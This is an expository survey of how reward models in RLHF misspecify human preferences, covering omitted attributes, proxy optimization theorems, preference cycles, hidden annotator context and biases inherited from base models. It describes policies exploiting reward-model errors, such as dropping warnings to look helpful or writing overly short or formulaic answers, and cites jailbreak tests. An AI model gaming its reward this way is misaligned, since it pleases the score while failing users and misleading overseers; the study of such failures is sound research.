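A policy trained on the reward with the 0.2 weight gains 0.2 reward for each unit of helpfulness it adds, however it adds it. But the change in true reward depends on how caution changes in the policy's own responses.

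| Change in caution per added unit of helpfulness | Change in learned reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Falls by 0.4, as in the training pairs | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Falls by 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

A policy that becomes more helpful by deleting warnings could end up in the last row. With the weight of −0.2, the policy would score higher by becoming less helpful. That would be fine if caution rose by 0.6 for each unit of helpfulness lost, as the training pairs suggest. But a vague answer is also less helpful, and each unit of helpfulness lost this way lowers the true reward by a full point while still raising the score.

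Tien and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which missing features influence the true reward but the learner does not observe them. Test pairs from the same source as the training pairs won't reveal a missing feature, because the correlation in the training data still holds in them.

### Optimizing an incomplete list of attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that keeps optimizing a reward that leaves something out. The state of the world is described by $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with each one. The machine optimizes a proxy that depends on fewer than $L$ attributes and rises with each of those. Resources are limited, which the model represents with a constraint function $C$ that rises with every attribute. Only states with $C \le 0$ are feasible. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.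 The machine moves through feasible states until the proxy reaches, or gets arbitrarily close to, its highest feasible value.

The first proof shows that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the machine could increase the proxy by slightly lowering one of these attributes and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

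Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a utility of 18. As it increases the proxy, it may pass through 5 for all four, which gives the highest possible utility, 20. It ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for diversity and well-being. The proxy has then risen from 6 to 14.1, while utility has fallen from 18 to 14.1. The proxy weighs revenue against engagement correctly throughout, so this kind of failure doesn't require distorted weights.

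The main theorem gives a condition under which the loss can become arbitrarily large: for every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or has utility below $u$. Optimization then eventually pushes utility down to $u$ or lower, however low $u$ is, if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the compactness condition is necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

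Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the theorem does not show that optimizing a proxy makes things worse when the lower bounds are not low enough. If the recommender had started with 2 for every attribute, utility would have risen from 8 to 14.1. The compactness condition also excludes any utility function with a floor, although proxies can plainly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned attribute starts above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. If this holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. It holds for the recommender that starts at a utility of 18, because the highest possible utility without any diversity is 17.3.

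Neth's condition is more useful for reward models because it depends only on whether losing the missing attribute entirely would be worse than the present situation. Even so, the theoretical model fits RLHF loosely. A response of limited length must trade detail against caveats, but a better policy can sometimes improve both, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model stops optimization early. Neither analysis shows how quickly the harm arrives.

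Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the machine keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, because then any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. If the list of mentioned attributes is also updated regularly, the process leads to the best feasible state, under further assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$. Neth objects that keeping the unmentioned attributes fixed requires measuring them, and they were left out because they were hard to measure.

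### Merged features

Merging two attributes into one feature fixes the trade-off between them. Suppose the reward model's only feature is the sum of accuracy $a$ and warmth $m$, so $r = g(a + m)$. Adding a point of accuracy then changes the score by the same amount as adding a point of warmth, so the trade-off rate is 1 wherever the score changes, whatever the annotators chose.

In the antibiotics example, the curt answer scored 9 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, a total of 11. An answer that scores 5 for accuracy and 6 for warmth has the same total, so it must get the same reward. If 90% of annotators prefer the curt answer, the reward model still predicts 50%, and its loss on the pair is 0.37 higher than if it had predicted 90%.

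Merging responses does no harm when annotators treat them alike, as they might two paraphrases. Dong and colleagues prove a version of this for annotators whose utilities change smoothly with the text. If the features merge only responses within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, the mean squared error in predicted preferences is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^{2\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ describes how smooth the utilities are. The result is useful only if responses that are close under the chosen distance also have similar utilities. Edit distance, one of the paper's suggestions, puts "antibiotics will help" very close to "antibiotics won't help", although annotators' utilities for the two differ sharply.

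### Finer features and preference cycles

We might expect that a reward model with enough features could fit any set of preferences. But pooled preferences can form a cycle, which no single score can reproduce. Take three responses:

| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A third of the annotators care only about accuracy, a third only about warmth and a third only about brevity. Each annotator's preferences are consistent, but two thirds of the annotators prefer response P to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R, and two thirds prefer R to P.

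Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score difference of $\log 2$. Going round the cycle, the three differences should add up to $3 \log 2$, or about 2.08. But for any scores at all,

$$[r(P) - r(Q)] + [r(Q) - r(R)] + [r(R) - r(P)] = 0.$$

The best compromise scores all three equally and predicts 50% for every pair.

Dong and colleagues use the same majorities, with yes-or-no features of (1,0) for P, (0,1) for Q and (1,1) for R. With only the first feature, the reward model has to give P and R the same score. With both features, it can give all three different scores, but no scores can match the cycle in the majorities.

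Their main result splits the loss into two parts that correspond to these two problems. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled preference for a pair, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that have the same features as that pair. For any reward built on the features $\phi$, the excess loss over a perfect predictor of pooled preferences is exactly

$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

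The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows with the difference between them. The embedding loss comes from averaging over responses that the features merge, while the agreement cost comes from fitting a single score to preferences that may contain cycles.

They then derive a lower bound,

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2e_d + \tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_d^{\,\delta}, \qquad \ell_\delta = \log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

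Here $d$ is the number of features and $e_d$ is the mean squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p_\phi$. The term $\bar P_d^{\,\delta}$ is the probability that three random responses, as seen through the features, form a cycle in which every majority is at least $\tfrac12 + \delta$. It gives less weight to cycles that include a very lopsided majority. The excess loss is at least the sum of two penalties, one for what the features fail to capture and one for the cycles that remain when responses are seen through the features.

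The bound assumes that no score difference is larger than the one $\tilde p_\phi$ implies for that pair. If the features are also nested, meaning that each larger set can distinguish everything a smaller set could, $e_d$ never rises as features are added. Dong and colleagues also show that the cycle term is at least some fixed amount minus $3e_d/\delta^2$, a lower bound that never falls as features are added. This lower bound is weak, because for cycles with majorities of at least 70% it is uninformative unless the features already predict pooled preferences to within about three percentage points.

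Dong and colleagues conclude that representations can be too rich as well as too poor, and that the best size depends on the dataset. The split is exact, but the conclusion needs qualifying. When the larger feature set contains the smaller one, a head on the larger set can give the new features zero weight and reproduce any reward that was available before, so adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. In the three-response example, the best reward has a loss of 0.057 on each pair, with one feature or with both. The second feature turns embedding loss into an equal amount of agreement cost.

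This argument can fail because the limit on score differences changes with the features. If the finer features show that annotators are split exactly 50–50 between two responses, the limit forces the two to have equal scores, even if unequal scores would fit the other pairs better. Dong and colleagues call the limit mild, but ordinary reward-model training does not impose it.

The researchers ran experiments on a synthetic dataset and three real ones: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). The synthetic dataset had several types of annotator, whose preferences combined a shared ranking, a cyclic component and noise. Pretrained sentence encoders supplied the features for the real data. The researchers gave one score to each group of items with the same features and fitted the scores to the pooled preferences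 by gradient descent. As the number of features grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

The two parts moved in opposite directions, which supports the theory. The rise in the total is harder to interpret. It could not happen with nested features and fully fitted scores, so the fitting may have been unfinished or the features not fully nested. The experiments also did not train a language model as a reward model, so they are weak evidence that a real one would improve with fewer features. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) did train such models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on datasets with conflicting preferences. They found that the larger models handled the conflicts better, but larger models differ in much more than their features.

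### Direct preference optimization and joint training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is the probability-based kind that Razin and colleagues compared with linear heads. This reward still gives each response a single number, so preference cycles cause the same problem. Dong and colleagues prove that DPO's excess loss splits in the same way and has a lower bound of the same form. DPO's reward is also a sum over the words of the response, but this adds no loss if the features show where two responses start to diverge.

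Another question is whether training the features and the reward together would find the best balance. In a model of this process, each round fits a reward and then shifts the distribution of responses towards those that score highly, in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$. The embedding error rises in the next round if the pairs the features predict badly tend to have high scores. The frequency of cycles changes by a similar rule, and the fitting does not control the direction of either change. The process can settle only when every response in the data has the same reward. In a ten-round synthetic run, total excess loss rose, while agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of features.

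This result applies to joint training in which the distribution of responses shifts, but most reward models train their encoder and head together on a fixed dataset. In the result's setup, these shifts also accumulate without any pull back towards the starting policy, so the process can stop only once the reward no longer favours any response. With the usual penalty for drifting from that policy, the process could settle while the reward still favoured some responses over others.

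### Pooling annotators with different trade-offs

Pooling annotators changes the learned trade-off even without cycles. Suppose three quarters of annotators give accuracy and warmth a weight of 1 each, and the other quarter give accuracy 9 and warmth 1. The average weight on accuracy is 3. But when two responses differ only by a point of accuracy, the first group picks the more accurate one 73% of the time and the second group almost always does. The pooled rate is 80%, which corresponds to a weight of 1.38. An annotator with a strong preference still makes only one choice per pair, so the learned trade-off is much closer to the majority's than to the average.

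In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, including who the annotator is and which instructions they were following. Adding more features of the response cannot supply this information. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about grants for low-income families. If 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 20, showing it is worth 3.2 units on average. But the reward model gives showing it the lower score, because 80% of students prefer not to see it.

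When annotators compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can give each response any score, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that annotators prefer a response to another in the set. As a result, the response most annotators prefer can get a lower reward. Suppose 60% of annotators rank an accurate answer first, a warm one second and a rambling one third, while the other 40% rank them warm, rambling, accurate. The accurate answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The warm answer beats the accurate one 40% of the time and the rambling one every time, an average of 70%, so it gets the higher reward. Without the rambling answer in the data, the accurate one would get the higher reward. The learned trade-off between accuracy and warmth therefore depends on which other responses annotators saw.

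Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's utility, training recovers the order of average utilities, under mild conditions. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover that order from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how much people care. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so average utility is not necessarily the better target.

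In their experiment with language models, pooling shifted a trade-off. Annotators labelled half of a dataset for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

| Training labels | Jailbreak prompts on which the harmful response scored higher | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
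|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model lies between the other two. Its position probably depends partly on how many labels of each kind the dataset contains, since Zeng and colleagues point out that mixing datasets implicitly weights each by its share of the examples.

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear social choice, in which the annotators' rankings and the learned ranking must all come from weighted sums of fixed features. They prove that under this restriction, Bradley–Terry training and a broad class of similar methods can reverse even a unanimous preference. In an example adapted from their construction, three quarters of annotators give playfulness a weight of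 1 and clarity a weight of 3, and the rest give playfulness −1 and clarity 0.

| Response | Playfulness | Clarity | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.51 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 1.44 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.80 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.72 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.07 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, the majority because it is clearer and the minority because it is less playful. But when every annotator ranks all six responses without error, the Bradley–Terry fit has weights of about 0.71 for playfulness and 0.08 for clarity, and ranks C first. Most of the comparisons are between responses from different groups (A, B and C), and playfulness alone accounts for those fairly well. One point of clarity is worth three points of playfulness to the majority, but about a ninth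 of a point in the learned reward.

Finer features would fix this. If the reward model could score all six responses separately, it would rank them by Borda count, which never reverses a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues instead keep the linear reward and change how they fit it. For each place in the ranking, they take the responses that a linear reward can put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and choose the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. This rule respects unanimous preferences and reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can also achieve both properties.

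### Several rewards, or no single score

Cycles and hidden context are reasons to doubt that one score is enough, but they don't justify coarser features, which only hide the disagreement from the reward model. One alternative is to train a separate reward for each objective or group of annotators and combine them explicitly, so that someone chooses the trade-off deliberately. This requires recording which objective or group each label came from.

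Siththaranjan and colleagues' method needs no such record. Their reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response, which is wide where annotators' choices conflict. On the pooled data, one version scored the harmful response higher on 32.1% of jailbreak prompts when they compared average scores, but on only 13.4% when they compared scores near the bottom of each distribution, with no loss of accuracy at judging helpfulness. The version that gives each response a mean and a variance still cannot represent a majority cycle, because it always ranks the response with the higher mean first.

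A preference model can represent a cycle of preferences. It takes two responses together and outputs the probability that people prefer one to the other, without scoring either separately. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers use such a model to train a policy that no other policy beats on average. For the cycle among P, Q and R, that policy gives each response a third of the time. Finer features don't reduce the model's agreement with people's preferences, because its predictions don't have to be consistent with a single ranking.

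Developers who leave out a feature because annotators disagree about it may not get the neutral reward they want. Unless annotators' preferences about the attribute cancel out, omitted-variable bias will give some of its weight to any visible feature that correlates with it, and the reward will favour one side through that feature.

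## Reward models built on different base models

Developers usually choose a language reward model's features indirectly, by choosing a base model that learned its features from predicting text. They then train that model on preference pairs. Two teams that use the same pairs but different base models can therefore start with different features and learn different trade-offs where the pairs don't determine them.

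### Scoring every one-word answer

One way to look for such differences is exhaustive token search, which Christian, Kirk and colleagues introduced in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). A token is the unit of text a language model reads, often a word or part of one. The researchers took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for a model built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for one built on Meta's Llama 3. This finds the exact highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, without researchers having to guess which answers to test.

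One study searched ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. A single developer trained two of the ten on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama-based one to "freedom".

The Llama-based model scores "freedom" 1.08 points above "love". Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap predicts that 75% of annotators would prefer "freedom". The Gemma-based model scores "love" more than 0.4 points above every form of "freedom". But the Llama-based model also scores "LOVE" 0.97 points above "love", so capitalizing the word raises its score almost as much as replacing it with "freedom".

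The researchers compared the token rankings of every pair of the ten models to see how far the base model explained their differences. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reports that whether two models shared a base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how their rankings differed (R² = 0.27).

The 27% figure probably overstates the base model's effect. When Christian and colleagues added developer, size and leaderboard position to the regression in the 2025 paper, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the effect. In the best-fitting version, its coefficient was 0.69, compared with 0.05 for the base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while the Llama-based ones ranked between 10th and 20th, so models with the same base also tended to be close on the leaderboard. Those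 three Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters each, and no Llama-based model in the set has more than 8 billion. Ten models are too few to separate the effects of base model, size and leaderboard position.

### Agency and communion

In the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues replaced the informal reading of word lists with dictionaries that psychologists had validated. One dictionary covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). They used 54 differently worded prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. For each prompt and each of the same ten reward models, they took the median rank of the words in each dictionary category.

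On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, where Llama-based models ranked communion words relatively higher as answers for the worst thing. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that Llama-based models score agency words highly whatever the question.

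The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were a little under half a standard deviation apart. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Llama-based models also favored agency only relative to Gemma-based models. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models, and 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

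A second dictionary covers five moral themes. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher on both kinds of prompt, which could mean that those models give the words high scores regardless of context. The evidence for a difference in values is therefore much stronger for agency and communion than for most of the moral themes.

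### The same pattern before preference training

If the difference comes from the base models, it should appear in them before any reward model training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher, while Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, and the pattern again reversed on negative prompts. This held for both the purely pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which developers usually build reward models on.

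They then expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. If we train a policy $\pi_1$ on a reward $r$, with the usual penalty for drifting from the start, the ideal result is a policy $\pi_2$ proportional to $\pi_1 e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

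where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. We can put any two language models into this formula, so we can ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama, although nobody trained one from the other.

The raw formula gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would write. Suppose a fragment of computer code has a probability of $10^{-12}$ in Gemma and $10^{-9}$ in Llama. Its log ratio is 6.9, compared with 1.8 for a word that rises from 10% to 60%. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models. The word then scores 0.63 and the code fragment almost zero. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure ranked those ten words as the largest changes.

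For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 shared tokens in the comparison from Gemma 2B to Llama 3B. A formatting mark for bold text scored lowest, followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size. Model size is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two families, though all 21 comparisons used the same prompt.

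### Training on the same preference pairs

None of this shows that reward models keep the difference when everything else about their training is the same. To test that, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 3B, with identical data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 pairs. They also drew sets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another, Unified Feedback.

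On Skywork, they repeated the token search every 1,000 training steps with the "greatest thing ever" prompt. The gap between the two models was widest at the first measurement, narrowed over the first four and then stopped closing. The words that moved most fit this pattern: the Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "decision". (Murthy and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found a similar narrowing without convergence in policies.)

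The number of pairs mattered, but their source made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma. But the reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B, favoured communion even more than Gemma's, and its gap from the other two remained after training on 106,000 pairs. During training on Skywork, that gap did not narrow and may have widened.

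The Qwen result is hard to explain if a reward model only starts with its base model's preferences and gradually loses them, because more training on the same pairs should then bring the models together. A widening gap would suggest that the base model also affects what the reward model learns from the pairs. But the experiment was exploratory, and its training curve comes from one prompt.

The paper also includes two reward models, built by other researchers on Llama and Gemma, that still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. These models kept the base model's word-prediction layer, and their training included a term that preserved their ability to generate text. That term may have kept their features close to the original ones, so 630,000 pairs might still be enough to close the gap in ordinary training. The smaller experiments used low-rank adaptation, which limits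 how far the encoder can change, so full training might have removed more of the gap.

How differences in word probabilities carry over into rewards is unclear. A new reward head normally starts with random weights, so the base model's probabilities do not automatically become rewards. By the first measurement, the models had been trained on about 16,000 pairs, enough to start giving weight to the base model's existing features. Some of those features may encode how probable a response is under the base model. If annotators tend to prefer responses to which the base model also assigns high probability, training will give these features positive weights, and a Llama-based reward model will score "Freedom" highly even if no annotator compared it with "Love".

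The 2025 search gives this explanation some support. How common a word is in English matters a great deal in predicting text, but it should not affect how good an answer is. Yet on the "greatest thing" prompt, eight of the ten reward models gave significantly higher scores to more common words, and five of them still did after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. On the "worst thing" prompt, seven models did so before this correction and eight after it.

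### Different random seeds and ensembles

Llama and Gemma differ in many ways, but the base models in an earlier experiment were much more alike. For *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Google pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size had the same architecture, vocabulary and collection of training text. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, the researchers then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

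On test data like the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy on a dataset of helpful dialogue averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The models disagreed much more when the researchers used them to choose among responses from a policy. With 16 candidate responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time, on both dialogue and summarization. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked a response also scored that response higher than models from other runs did. Larger models still disagreed, and training a policy with reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

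This is the cleanest evidence here that something inherited from pretraining affects rewards, because differences in model family cannot explain it. The different seeds presumably led the copies to encode text somewhat differently, and the preference pairs did not determine which reward to learn from those encodings. The result is less informative about trade-offs, since Eisenstein and colleagues measured whether reward models agreed, not how much accuracy each would give up for brevity or warmth. It also raises the question of how much two reward models would differ if both started from Llama, which the Llama and Gemma comparison does not answer because its seeds were fixed.

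If reward models make different errors, combining several should help. An ensemble scores a response with each of its members and combines the scores, for example by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Suppose one of five members gives an off-topic answer a score of 2 and the others give it −1. The median is −1, so the mistaken score doesn't change the result. But if all five members give a wordy, unhelpful answer a score of 1, all three rules also give it 1.

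Preference pairs don't determine each reward's zero point, so one member may give every answer to a question 10 points more than another does, which would make a median of their scores meaningless. The researchers therefore added a small penalty to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to about zero.

Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and both worked better than single reward models. But policies still exploited errors that all the members of an ensemble shared. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers.

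Mixing Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models in an ensemble might add more variety, but the two families also share errors. Christian and colleagues had their ten reward models rank more than 7,000 items from Wikipedia and compared the results with rankings from 12,515 users of a website. Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.55 between pairs of reward models but only 0.29 between a reward model and the users. The users were not a representative sample, and they could see pictures of the items. Still, averaging the ten models would preserve any errors they share. Even where the families differ, as on agency and communion, there is no reason to expect their average to match the trade-off annotators would choose.

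### What else a reward model inherits

Several larger comparisons have trained many base models on the same preference data, though they measured accuracy instead of trade-offs. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best one of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. They tuned the learning rate for each model, which makes it fairer to compare the models' best performance but means that the training was not identical.

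Their results also show that a base model's training after pretraining affects the strengths of the reward model built on it. A reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, while one built on Tulu 3 SFT, a version of the same model further trained on example responses, scored 84.2. With the same preference data, a reward model built on Hermes 3, another descendant of Llama 3.1 8B, came within about a point of the Tulu one on safety (83.8 against 84.9) and difficult chat (71.3 against 70.8), but scored much lower on reasoning (74.0 against 85.8).

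In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found similar differences between families. In their test, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four. The table shows the best reward model they trained from each base model, using the same combination of two preference datasets.

| Base model | Mathematics | Safety | Factuality | Average over six areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
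| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.7% | 89.6% | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 71.6% | 79.8% | 74.7% | 73.3% |

The averages are almost equal, but Qwen's reward model is about ten points better at mathematics and ten points worse at safety. This may affect trade-offs indirectly, because a reward model that often cannot distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones will rank more of them by tone or length. The gap in mathematics also depends on the data. It fell to 0.6 points when the researchers used only one of the two datasets, a mixture made for the Tulu models. The mathematics test has only 183 prompts, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

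Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer text from their own base models. They had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu rank ordinary-length responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked its own family's responses slightly higher than the other groups did. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data favoured Tulu's responses more, but reward models still favoured their base model's family when the researchers separated the results by training data. This fits the idea that a reward model retains some of its base model's information about which text is likely.

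The match between the policy's base model and the reward model's also affected reinforcement learning. A Tulu policy began with an average of 54.1 on nine benchmarks. With good reward models from the Tulu family and suitable training prompts, it reached between 59.5 and 60.7. With reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it reached only 54.5 to 56.4, even though these reward models scored higher on RewardBench 2. Tulu and Llama Instruct were built from the same pretrained model, so pretraining alone cannot explain the difference.

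### Are the features responsible?

The controlled experiments are good evidence that the base model affects the learned reward, but weaker evidence that its features do, because Llama, Gemma and Qwen also differ in size, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The tokenizer matters particularly for exhaustive token search, because a word that is one token for Llama may be several for Gemma. To handle this, the researchers compared only shared tokens in some analyses, which leaves out part of each vocabulary. Different pretraining data is less of a confound, since learning from different text is one of the main ways base models come to have different features.

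One-word answers also differ greatly from what reward models normally score. Preference datasets consist mostly of full responses, so they provide little evidence about whether "Freedom" should score higher than "Love", and the base model has the most room to influence the result. We should expect smaller differences on ordinary answers. The 2025 paper searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best short sequences it found included "LOVE" and "LIFE" surrounded by formatting marks. But those searches used only one Gemma-based model, so they cannot show whether the difference between Gemma and Llama persists in longer answers.

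Word rankings also don't give a trade-off rate, because they show which of two values scores higher when an answer can express only one. If a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near family, a good answer will probably discuss both independence and relationships. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model could rank "Freedom" and "Love" differently and still rank two such answers in the same order.

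Some variation between reward models does not come from their features. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained one reward model from Gemma 2B, froze its encoder, added nine more linear heads and trained all ten on the same preference data. Every head therefore used the same 2,048 features. On each of four sets of test prompts, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also varied across heads, so the heads did not differ only by a constant offset.

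Much of this disagreement may come from short training. The optimizer, a version of Adam, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. With 2,060 steps and a learning rate that starts at 0.00001 and declines, few weights could have moved by much more than 0.01. A common default for a head of this size starts each weight at a random value between -0.022 and 0.022. If Banerjee and colleagues used something similar, the nine new heads would have kept much of their random starting weights. Longer training with a small weight penalty would move the heads toward the same weights, because a penalized linear fit on fixed features has only one solution.

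To isolate the effect of the features, researchers could freeze one base model, run a set of preference pairs through it and save the features from several layers. They would then fit the same kind of linear head to each layer's features, with the same pairs and penalty, until the weights stopped changing. This would hold the tokenizer, model size, pretraining and random seed constant. To compare the trade-offs, they would need test responses in which, say, accuracy and warmth vary separately. Repeating the fits on random subsets of the pairs would show how much of any difference between layers was noise.

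Layers differ in what information they contain as well as in how they encode it. An early layer, for example, may have no usable feature for accuracy at all. A second set of fits could isolate the effect of encoding by taking a single layer and stretching the direction that best predicts warmth by a factor of three. This loses no information, so any change in the trade-off between accuracy and warmth would come from the encoding alone. The linear theory predicts the largest change when few training pairs separate accuracy from warmth.

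## Attributes and rubrics chosen by people

Developers can choose the features themselves, as Abbeel and Ng did for highway driving, instead of leaving them to a base model. Two newer designs apply this idea to language models. In one, a reward model predicts separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, then combines them. In the other, a language model checks each response against a rubric, a list of written criteria, usually weighted.

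### Separate scores and a gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 named objectives. They froze the encoder of a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B and fitted a linear layer that predicts a rating for each objective. Ratings contain more information than comparisons, because two responses rated 1 and 5 produce the same preference label as two rated 2 and 3.

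A small network called the gate then reads the prompt, but not the response, and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on preference pairs with everything else frozen. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y),$$

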